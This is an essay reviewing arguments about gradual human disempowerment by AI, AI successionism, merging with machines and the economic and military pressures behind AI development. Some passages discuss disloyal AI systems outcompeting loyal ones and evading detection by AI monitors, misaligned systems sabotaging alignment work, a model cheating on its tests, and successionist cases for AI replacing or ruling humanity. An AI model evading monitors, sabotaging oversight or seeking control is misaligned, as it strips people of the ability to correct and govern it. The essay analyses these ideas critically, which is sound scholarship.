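Governments also depend on people to carry out their orders. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and officials can delay a policy or leak it to the press. AI systems in the same jobs might obey any order. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model of the choice among redistribution, repression and limits on automation, in which automation and repression reinforce each other. Humans could also lose control without a coup. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians who passed them and handled citizens' complaints, and no person understood the whole system well enough to object.

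Countries that live on oil revenue provide a rough test, because their governments also receive money without needing much work from most citizens. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay on how technology shapes politics, uses this comparison to argue that citizens whose work nobody needs must rely on the kindness of rulers or on whatever power they still have, and that neither is reliable. Irwin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil while their citizens mostly live in abject poverty. The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and healthcare. Most Saudis do lack a say in how their country is run, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of people living comfortably without political influence than of a government neglecting its citizens.

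Studies of many countries disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian.

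Norway is the best-known success. It invests its petroleum revenue in a public fund, and *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) treats the fund as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated income into broad public wealth. *Margin Play* (2026), a study of oil exploration off Brazil, repeats the common explanation that Norway did so much better than Nigeria because it built strong institutions before or alongside its oil industry. Norway had been a democracy for decades when production began in 1971.

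But Norway is not a full test of the theory, because Norwegians still do the country's other work and pay taxes on it, so their government has always needed them. The Gulf monarchies pose a different problem for the theory. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there and have almost no political influence, while citizens, whose labour matters less, receive most of the benefits. Citizenship evidently matters apart from labour. If the comparison with oil holds, people would do best to secure a legal claim on income from AI while governments still need them. This is why Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to pass their tax in advance.

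### Culture, and how one loss speeds another

Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out. AI could weaken this cultural safeguard because it can write songs, news and sermons and keep people company. Harmful ideas could then spread even if the people who held them did badly. Signs of this might include people spending more time with AI companions than with one another, or a growing belief that human judgement is just an inefficiency.

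*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is social media, where it says recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Experiments give this less support than one might expect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The users' political attitudes barely changed. Talking with an AI every day might have a much larger effect than the order of posts, but this experiment didn't test that.

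Individuals could lose control in a similar way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI adviser. It measures the loss by comparing what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they achieve later, judged by their original goals. As the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less without it, even if their goals never change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, connects such reliance to the wider economy. People will probably compete with others who work with AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those who work with AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs.

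If people lost control of one system, they could lose control of others faster. Suppose firms automate and wages fall. AI companies then have more money for lobbying. The government now relies on them for revenue and relaxes the rules that slow them down, so automation speeds up. Meanwhile, people get their news and advice from those companies' products and come to see the change as natural.

The same connections could protect people. Customers can reward culture that is good for them, voters can tax AI companies, and a society alarmed by one failure may guard against the next. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička thinks they treat people as onlookers, although workers have fought new machines at least since the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811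 and 1812. Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023, and many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that the decline is inevitable. But the Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also considered revolt, and expected that AI-equipped security forces could contain it. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed before automation has gone very far.

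### What the labour market shows so far

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which suggests that AI's ability to replace people is growing quickly. But the newer score belongs to a single model, and two other leading models scored only about 21% in the results Anthropic published with it.

Employment has changed much less. Chatbots can do much of the work in call centres, where global employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, although that doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. In the Philippines,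 however, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association figure cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026).

In programming, greater output at one stage can fail to reach the customer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports on a study of a wider range of software by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This is probably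 because people still have to decide what to build, check it and find users for it.

This resembles the stage in Growiec and colleagues' model at which people still do some essential tasks and so keep a large share of income. That stage may not last, because AI scores on the Remote Labor Index, which covers whole projects, are rising fast. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether displacement is visible yet across the economy. Irwin and colleagues cite research that found harm to early-career workers in exposed jobs but not to experienced ones. They also warn that a transition can be long and painful even if it ends well. In Britain, real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly, a period known as Engels' Pause.

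None of these numbers measures human influence directly. People could keep their jobs but merely approve what AI proposes. Voters could also keep firm control over the proceeds from AI even if employment fell.

### Owners, voters and loyal machines

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people may stop earning wages, but points out that people own the machines and would therefore receive the income they generate. If AI systems earned wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects a dangerous concentration of power among a few people rather than a loss of power by everyone. Davidson can imagine all humans losing power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration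 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If Davidson is right, humans would remain the dominant species, but only a few people would hold that power.

Ownership protects people only if somebody enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can keep earning, but people who live entirely off investments may have nothing to fall back on. Formal rights can also outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has no say in how the government spends it. But English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. Owners who saw that they were losing control might also fight to keep it.

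Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models what would happen if AI had goals of its own and gave no weight to human welfare. People and AI divide a stock of resources. Let *x* be the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, and let *θ* be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help. Provided that *x* is also enough to sustain human workers and institutions, a deal can benefit both sides only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. For example, if people need 10% of the resources, a deal can support them only while the AI would lose more than 10% of its productivity without them.

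This condition includes the AI's independence from people but not its capability. Economic growth helps by reducing *x*, because people can live as well as before on a smaller share. But once the AI no longer needs people at all, no share is small enough, because the AI could use whatever they keep. People would then need either the ability to seriously harm the AI's interests or an AI that cared about them. Mohseni compares them to American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

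The model assumes that AI acts for itself, which the owners Davidson describes would try to prevent. Mohseni replies that if AI remains a tool, the same problem arises between the people who control it and everyone else. People who controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, would have bargaining power, but the wider public might have none. Mohseni accepts that an AI with limited needs might leave people alone. People end up worse off only if the AI takes resources they use or outbids them for those resources.

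Voters could intervene long before that. Davidson argues that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them, and that only a few governments and companies would need to cooperate. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but people can understand a danger for decades without dealing with it, as they have with climate change. Each government would also worry about falling behind its rivals, and leaders might accept arrangements that kept them rich and powerful for life but left nobody in control afterwards. Mohseni argues that once people had no leverage, another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself would have to enforce the law, so the law would protect people only if that enforcer was aligned with them.

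One possible safeguard is to give everyone an AI that faithfully represents their interests. Davidson expects truthful assistants to warn people, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, before they give away their power. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that such assistants would help but not be enough, because states and corporations would have them too. A large company can already afford better lawyers than most people, but those lawyers are human, and an individual can sometimes outwit them. With AI, the richer side could buy greater intelligence. A company's systems could also share information and pursue a single plan, while millions of personal assistants would have different instructions and might struggle to work together. Kulveit concludes that people also need institutions designed to preserve their power, something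 like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

Loyal systems would also have to survive competition with disloyal ones. Mohseni considers AI systems that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If loyal systems leave 20% of their resources to people and disloyal ones leave nothing, the disloyal ones spread unless their expected penalties are at least 20%. A 30% fine with a 50% chance of detection would not be enough, because the expected loss is only 15%. Developers can currently impose a far heavier penalty by deleting a misbehaving system, but only if they catch it. Monitoring by other AI systems becomes less reliable as disloyal systems spread among the monitors.

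Much of the disagreement is about how well aligned AI would be. Gradual disempowerment is a distinct danger mainly if AI systems are too well aligned to seize power but not well aligned enough to protect people's interests. Davidson doubts that this middle condition would last, because people would set huge numbers of AI systems to work on alignment. Mostly aligned systems might improve one another, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, which would bring back the danger of a takeover. Kulveit's point about institutions applies even if every system is loyal, because a system perfectly loyal to a company can harm everyone outside it.

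Davidson also asks why handing decisions to aligned AI should count as a loss. Such a system might be wiser and less selfish than any human government, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. People who handed over their decisions might get more of what they wanted than ever before. If they could not take those decisions back, they would also have given up their dominance, and some might think it a good exchange.

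## Arguments for handing over to machines or merging with them

Davidson's question of whether people would lose anything by letting wiser machines decide for them no longer sounds strange in San Francisco. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people there see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One employee of a large AI company was resigned to it, telling Teslo that he would not have chosen it but preferred it to everybody dying. Successionists, by contrast, welcome the prospect of machines replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and some would accept human extinction as part of it.

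Google co-founder Larry Page is an early example. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that he considers superintelligence "just the next step in evolution" and has dismissed efforts to protect humanity from it as "speciesist". Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes a 2025 symposium in New York about what would make an AI a worthy successor to humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Their attendance doesn't prove they agreed with the idea, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. The AI researcher David Krueger also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Nobody seems to have counted how many people in the industry hold this view.

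*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests why the idea that machines should replace humanity might spread whether or not it is true. Thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, but less so for people who see humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable. Comfort may also explain why other people believe humans will always be in charge, so the arguments for replacement still need an answer on their merits.

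### Machines as children

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an appealing case for letting intelligent machines take humanity's place. He expected the machines to work for people for a while and then seek their own fortunes, while people, like aged parents, would "silently fade away". He argued that the machines would be humanity's children, because people will have made them and passed human culture on to them, and that good parents are glad when their children surpass them and don't cling to authority.

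The claim about culture is more plausible now that AI learns from human writing. But parents leave the family home to their own children, including the less able ones, rather than to the most capable candidate, and humanity already has two billion children who expect to inherit the Earth. Parents also die whatever their children do, but a species has no fixed lifespan, so machines would not be replacing a humanity that was already about to die out.

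*Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar point with chimpanzees and llamas. Humans descended from apes much like chimpanzees. Suppose instead that chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. The chimpanzees would have had good reason to object, however good the llamas were. Moravec would reply that machines inherit human culture, whereas the llamas would not inherit chimpanzee culture. But if that were enough, an invader who had read all of a nation's books could claim to be its heir.

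To keep people out of poverty, Moravec proposed in a later book, *Robot*, taxing robot companies to pay everyone a pension. People would then depend on machines that no longer needed them, a position Mohseni considers precarious.

### Succession as the next step of evolution

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its successes), said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", as Jacobin reports. He explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

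1. No single authority runs the world, so humanity has no agreed view of what should happen.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.
5. Succession, either to AI or to people augmented by AI, is therefore inevitable.

Even if every premise of Sutton's argument is true, it supports only the prediction that succession will happen. To conclude that nobody should resist succession, he also needs to show that resistance would do harm or that succession would be good. People go to the doctor even though they will eventually die, and resistance that failed to prevent succession might likewise delay it for a century or change which machines took over. Either could matter a great deal to the people alive at the time.

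Sutton offers a reason to welcome a handover to machines. He sees a progression from dust to stars, then planets, then living things that copy themselves, and now beings that other beings design. He thinks people should be proud of bringing about such a large change. But we can learn little about a change's value from its size, since the asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs also caused a large change.

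Other successionists appeal to evolution. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, describes the movement in Vox as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Biology offers little support for this. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which can be a simpler body. The ancestors of tapeworms, for example, lost their guts because they did better without them. Even if nature did have such a drive, people would not be obliged to help it along, just as they are not obliged to leave a roof unrepaired because roofs tend to decay.

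### Minds of greater moral worth

Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, does not rely on inevitability. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly have it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. It would need to be conscious and to keep developing new powers. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, perhaps not the best one available. His argument runs roughly as follows:

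1. What matters morally is conscious experience and the value it makes possible, and the species of whoever has it is irrelevant.
2. An AI could have far richer experiences than people and spread them much further through the universe.
3. Whoever can carry the most value has the strongest claim to determine the future.
4. If such an AI existed, humanity should therefore hand over to it.

This is the hardest of the successionist arguments to dismiss, because people use something like it to justify their own power over animals. Anyone who thinks that human minds entitle humanity to decide what happens to cows has to explain why a much greater mind would not be entitled to decide what happens to humans. One could answer that humans never had a right to their power over animals, and that they owe animals more than they give them. One could also deny that greater worth brings authority, just as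 a family doesn't have to give up its house to a happier and more talented family that would get more out of it.

Faggella's conclusion also doesn't require anyone to disappear. If conscious machines would be valuable, people could make room for them and stay, since the universe has plenty of space. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can), thinks that building a flourishing superintelligence would be good but that there must be a way to do it without wiping out humanity. The case for replacement then depends on resources being scarce enough that people would be using matter and energy that machines could put to better use. But people might need only a tiny fraction of the total to live well.

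Successionists also need not want to maximise any one thing. A comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* gives the example of replacing every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus, which somebody might favour simply because they admire its character. But a world with only one character would lose nearly all the variety that people value in one another.

A worthy successor is also only a possibility, and the companies building actual AI systems are under commercial pressure. Faggella's argument applies to an AI with the qualities he describes, but gives no reason to think that the first superintelligence will have them. The commenter who would like to see a flourishing superintelligence objects to successionists that a misaligned one might promote neither human nor machine well-being. Samuel reports that successionists consider it wrong even to align AI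 with human values. If so, they give up the most obvious way to make the successor worthy. They could reply that they want an AI to be good rather than obedient, but they would still have to know how to make it good.

Some people at the symposium set a much lower standard. An AI company researcher told Samuel that the human spirit would live on because AI systems had learned from human writing, so on the cosmic level he was "okay with it". Any language model trained on human writing would meet that standard, including one that cheats on its tests.

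Nobody can yet tell whether an AI is conscious either. According to some theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so the right program would be conscious on any computer. Integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to physical structure, and its leading supporters think that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. Asking the AI settles little, because it has learned to talk about experience from people who have it. If these machines replaced humanity and felt nothing, the flame in Faggella's comparison would have gone out.

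Successionists could answer that even a small chance of a universe full of blissful minds outweighs everything on Earth. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for this reason. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, so a large enough number of happy machines can outweigh any loss. But the same reasoning favours finding out first whether the machines are conscious, because people could still build them afterwards, whereas a mistaken replacement might be permanent.

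### Humans as the problem

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich points out that humans are driving other species to extinction, and that they lie, steal, rape and murder. He traces much of this behaviour to evolution. Male langur monkeys that take over a troop, for example, kill the previous male's infants, and he cites research that having a stepfather is the best predictor that a child will suffer abuse. He thinks education can't remove tendencies this deep, at least without draconian measures. In his view, art and science used to justify humanity's existence despite all this, but if machines could carry on what is good in humanity and leave out the rest, people should build them and then let themselves go extinct.

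Dietrich's evidence is too weak for his conclusion. Some biologists he cites thought up to a fifth of all species could be gone within 30 years. Nineteen years later, recorded extinctions are far below that, although many probably go unrecorded. An evolved tendency also doesn't determine how people behave. Murder rates in Western Europe fell by more than 90% between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Societies changed people's behavior through courts, policing, schooling and other means.

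Dietrich's machines would run on humanity's best moral theories. Yet he says they would know no better than people do whether an act is right because of its results or because of the act itself. Their designers would have to choose between these theories or combine them somehow, and a mistake would remain after everyone who could object to it was gone. Dietrich also assumes that the mind is a kind of computation, so engineers will eventually find the algorithms behind human behaviour and remove the bad parts. But developers can't simply delete a vice from a system that learned it from human writing.

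The objection Dietrich takes most seriously is that his machines would be dull. They would be given a finished scientific view of the world and would never have believed that the sun was a god, so they might feel no awe and make no art. He replies that unsolved problems about consciousness and free will would be enough to fill them with wonder. That may be true, but such good and thoughtful machines could presumably also help people behave better, and Dietrich never explains why they should replace people instead.

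### Loyalty to one's own species

In his charge of speciesism, Page used a word that the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in defence of animals. Singer argues that giving less weight to a being's suffering because of its species resembles racism, since species and race are both irrelevant to how much the suffering hurts. If he is right, conscious machines would also have a claim to people's moral concern.

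Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude, after fair study, that the universe would be better without people. Williams thought that anyone who sided with the aliens would have misunderstood something, and that the natural question to ask such a person is which side they are on. Samuel similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. Machines could say the same of themselves, so this argument supports people's right to refuse to be replaced but doesn't show that only people matter.

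It is harder to say how far such loyalty should go. Hendrycks has proposed an ethics called eigenism that gives more weight to those closer to oneself. Critics in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* reply that people may also feel closer to others of their own sex or race, which would seem to excuse sexism and racism. One says that a table in the eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Another objects that Hendrycks treats impartial ethics as false because its conclusions are unwelcome, and points out that slave owners would also have found its conclusions unwelcome.

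Slavery is a poor parallel for succession, however. Impartial ethics required slave owners to stop harming other people, whereas successionists ask people to give up their future, and perhaps their lives, for beings that do not exist yet. Most people think parents may spend their savings on their own children rather than on strangers, but may not rob the strangers. A similar loyalty to humanity would allow people to keep control of the Earth, but not to torment any conscious machines they might make.

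### Merging as a middle way

If people could become as capable as the machines, they might not have to choose between obeying them and doing without them. De Garis's Cyborgs offered this compromise. According to Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that people must merge with machines to survive.

One way to merge with machines is through brain implants. Electrodes pick up the activity of nerve cells, a computer translates it into commands, and other devices can send signals back to the brain. Elon Musk said that he founded the implant company Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI, and its early patients, who are paralysed, have used their implants to move a cursor by thought. These patients still do all the thinking themselves, but for a merged mind to keep up with a superintelligence, the machine part would have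 to do nearly all of it. In chess, for some years after a computer beat the world champion, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone. Programs have since become so good that a human partner adds almost nothing. A merged mind might likewise do better without its human part.

The other route is uploading, which would mean scanning a brain in fine detail, building a model of how its parts behave and running the model on a computer. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

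Moravec described in *Mind Children* how moving into a computer might feel. A robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of an awake patient's brain. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation, and when the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty. In Moravec's view, the patient has moved into the computer, because a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter.

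But suppose the surgeon could make the same simulation without removing anything. The upload would wake up with all the patient's memories, but the patient would still be lying on the table and would probably not agree to die just because a copy existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this should trouble people less than it does, because what matters is that memories and character continue, even if the copy is not strictly the same person. For anyone who disagrees, uploading that destroys the brain kills the patient and leaves a copy. Altman may face this choice himself, since he has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading.

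Whether an upload would still be human depends on what one values in being human. It would have no body or biological descendants, but it would have a human past and human attachments, at least at first, which makes it closer to humans than any language model is. It could later speed itself up or remove its own grief, and after enough such changes the question might lose its meaning. Bostrom doesn't think this should put people off. In a 2006 essay quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he invites readers to imagine turning 170, feeling stronger than ever and having invented new forms of art. In his argument, unlike Faggella's, the person who changes also enjoys the benefit.

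People who refused to change could still lose most of their influence. An upload could copy itself a million times before an election, and if every mind had one vote, the copies would soon outvote everyone else. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Faggella interviewed in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, describes such a scenario in his book *The Age of Em*. Uploads do almost all the work, their economy doubles every month or so, and ordinary humans live off their investments at its edges. A biologist at the New York symposium told Samuel that only a select group of people would make it through the transformation.

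### What counts as successionism

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about these movements, objects to the term "AI successionism" as Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström have used it. Torres argues that the term covers only people who want newly built machines to displace humanity, and so obscures a larger group who want to become digital beings themselves. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist. Others want to create such beings but also keep ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this view hopeless because the new beings would find humans useless and want the resources humans consume.

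| Proposal | What happens to people | Who has the deciding influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule by a benevolent AI | They live on under its care | The AI |
| Replacement by newly built AI | They die out | The AI |
| Merging or uploading, with coexistence | Some change and others stay as they are | Probably those who have changed |
| Merging or uploading, with replacement | Some change and the rest die out | Those who have changed |

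Torres is right that merging could end badly for everyone who did not merge. But Samuel's article does discuss merging, and says that some people at the symposium were transhumanists who hoped to keep some version of humanity going. Häggström is also aware of the wider group. He has written that the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's recent paper on when to build superintelligence gives him nightmares.

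Torres also infers too quickly what people want from what they predict or hope for. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres is the one predicting that it would, and someone can favour uploading without sharing that prediction. Torres attributes the whole outlook to TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a loose group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. "Pro-extinctionist" has a similar fault, because it groups people willing to die for the sake of machines with people who hope to live forever.

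A remark by Musk showed that such views are easy to misread, or perhaps hard to interpret at all. In 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

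The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk meant a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk had recast his old warning but still stressed the risks of AI. The post may also have been partly a joke about terminology. President Trump had just renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", a change that Musk embraced, as *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) describes. Musk was replying to a user who pointed out that he had used similar words in 2014.

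An interview broadcast two weeks later is better evidence of what Musk thinks. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of his conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk said that people could not expect to keep control of machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. He expected such machines to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. He wanted developers to make AI curious and truthful so that it would find humanity worth preserving. Musk therefore seems to expect human dominance to end and to hope that humanity survives. Marcus's reading goes further, but in Musk's comparison people would still live within boundaries set by machines.

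### Whose consent

Handing over by consent means little if only a few people consent. Torres asserts that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want a superintelligence to take over, and suggests that trying to impose one could lead to war. Torres cites no survey, and de Garis's audiences split about evenly on whether to build godlike machines. But no one has asked humanity as a whole, and even Altman once said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why those involved got to decide what happened to him.

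Successionists might reply that each generation already replaces the last without anyone's consent. But the young don't take over by ending everyone else's family line, and the old can usually expect to live out their lives among people who remember them.

How much consent can justify depends on what people would give up. An adult can agree to be uploaded but cannot agree on a neighbour's behalf. A parliament can let an AI run the tax office and take the job back if it goes badly. Permanent rule by a superintelligence is harder to authorise because later generations could not reverse the decision. A majority vote could not justify killing the minority. Dietrich's peaceful extinction would need almost everyone to stop having children, and any community that refused would keep the species going. The alternative is force, but his machines are supposed to know that harming others is normally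 wrong.

Pressure can also make consent meaningless. If companies build superintelligence first and then offer people the choice of merging with it or becoming irrelevant, many people who would have preferred that nobody build it may agree to merge. Their agreement would mean more if they could refuse and still have a decent life and some say in how the world is run.

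## Why companies and states keep building more capable AI

Companies can build machines that end human dominance without anybody wanting it. Most of those who pay for advanced AI want profit, security or a useful product, and some of those who build it are afraid of it. The work continues because of money, military rivalry, scientific ambition, customer demand and the fear that somebody worse will build it first. Such strong incentives make a technology harder to refuse, though not inevitable.

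### Money that companies have already committed

A company that trains a better model can take customers from its rivals, and it will lose customers if it stops and its rivals pull ahead. It must also order chips and data centres long before it knows how much revenue they will bring in. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the planned 2026 investment of five American companies at up to $828 billion, not far below what the United States spends on defence in a year. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. Some of this has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. But *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts investment in AI alone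 at 3.6% of American output, compared with 2.2% for the railways at their peak and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms.

Companies once paid for such projects from their profits, but in the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies (all but Microsoft) spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total. It estimates their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, at more than $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely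 to spread to others.

A company that has borrowed to build a data centre needs revenue from it for many years, whereas one that funds research from spare profits can cancel it after a bad year. Offering a better model than its competitors is an obvious way for the indebted company to get that revenue. Its shareholders have also bought their shares at prices based on expectations of rapid growth. Executives who slowed down alone would have to explain the lost income to both lenders and shareholders.

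The drive to build more capable AI could weaken if investors lose confidence. The research firm Gartner forecasts that spending on AI data centres will far exceed the revenue from them through 2030 (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). Lenders were already more cautious by the autumn. New AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's figures, although borrowing varies a lot from month to month.

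### Military rivalry

A country can use the same AI model to find flaws in its own software or in someone else's. A government that sees a rival developing such a model can't tell whether the rival means to defend itself or attack, so it develops one too, and the rival then has the same worry. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It is more severe if governments believe that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a permanent military advantage.

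President Trump seems to hold something like this belief. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He allowed that there could be guardrails but described none, and he thought that winning would itself help with the risks. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

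China's president, Xi Jinping, sounds more cautious. At a White House summit in September, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But he has not offered to stop. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting he called AI and the digital economy engines of growth and urged countries to use AI to upgrade their industries. China would also benefit from a slower race while the United States restricts its supply of chips. Days before the meeting, Washington had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries.

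Governments would have less reason to race if they came to think that nobody could control a superintelligence, because building one first would then be worth little. Racing may also help the rival. According to an analysis described in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), China's progress depends closely on America's, so American regulation could slow both. This is plausible where Chinese developers learn from American research and products. But a follower can also overtake a leader that slows down, and nobody knows how much of its lead America would keep.

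### Fear that somebody worse will get there first

Some people who think AI might kill everyone still work at the leading companies building it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he left the industry altogether. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his complaint is that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under, not that it is fake. He thinks researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

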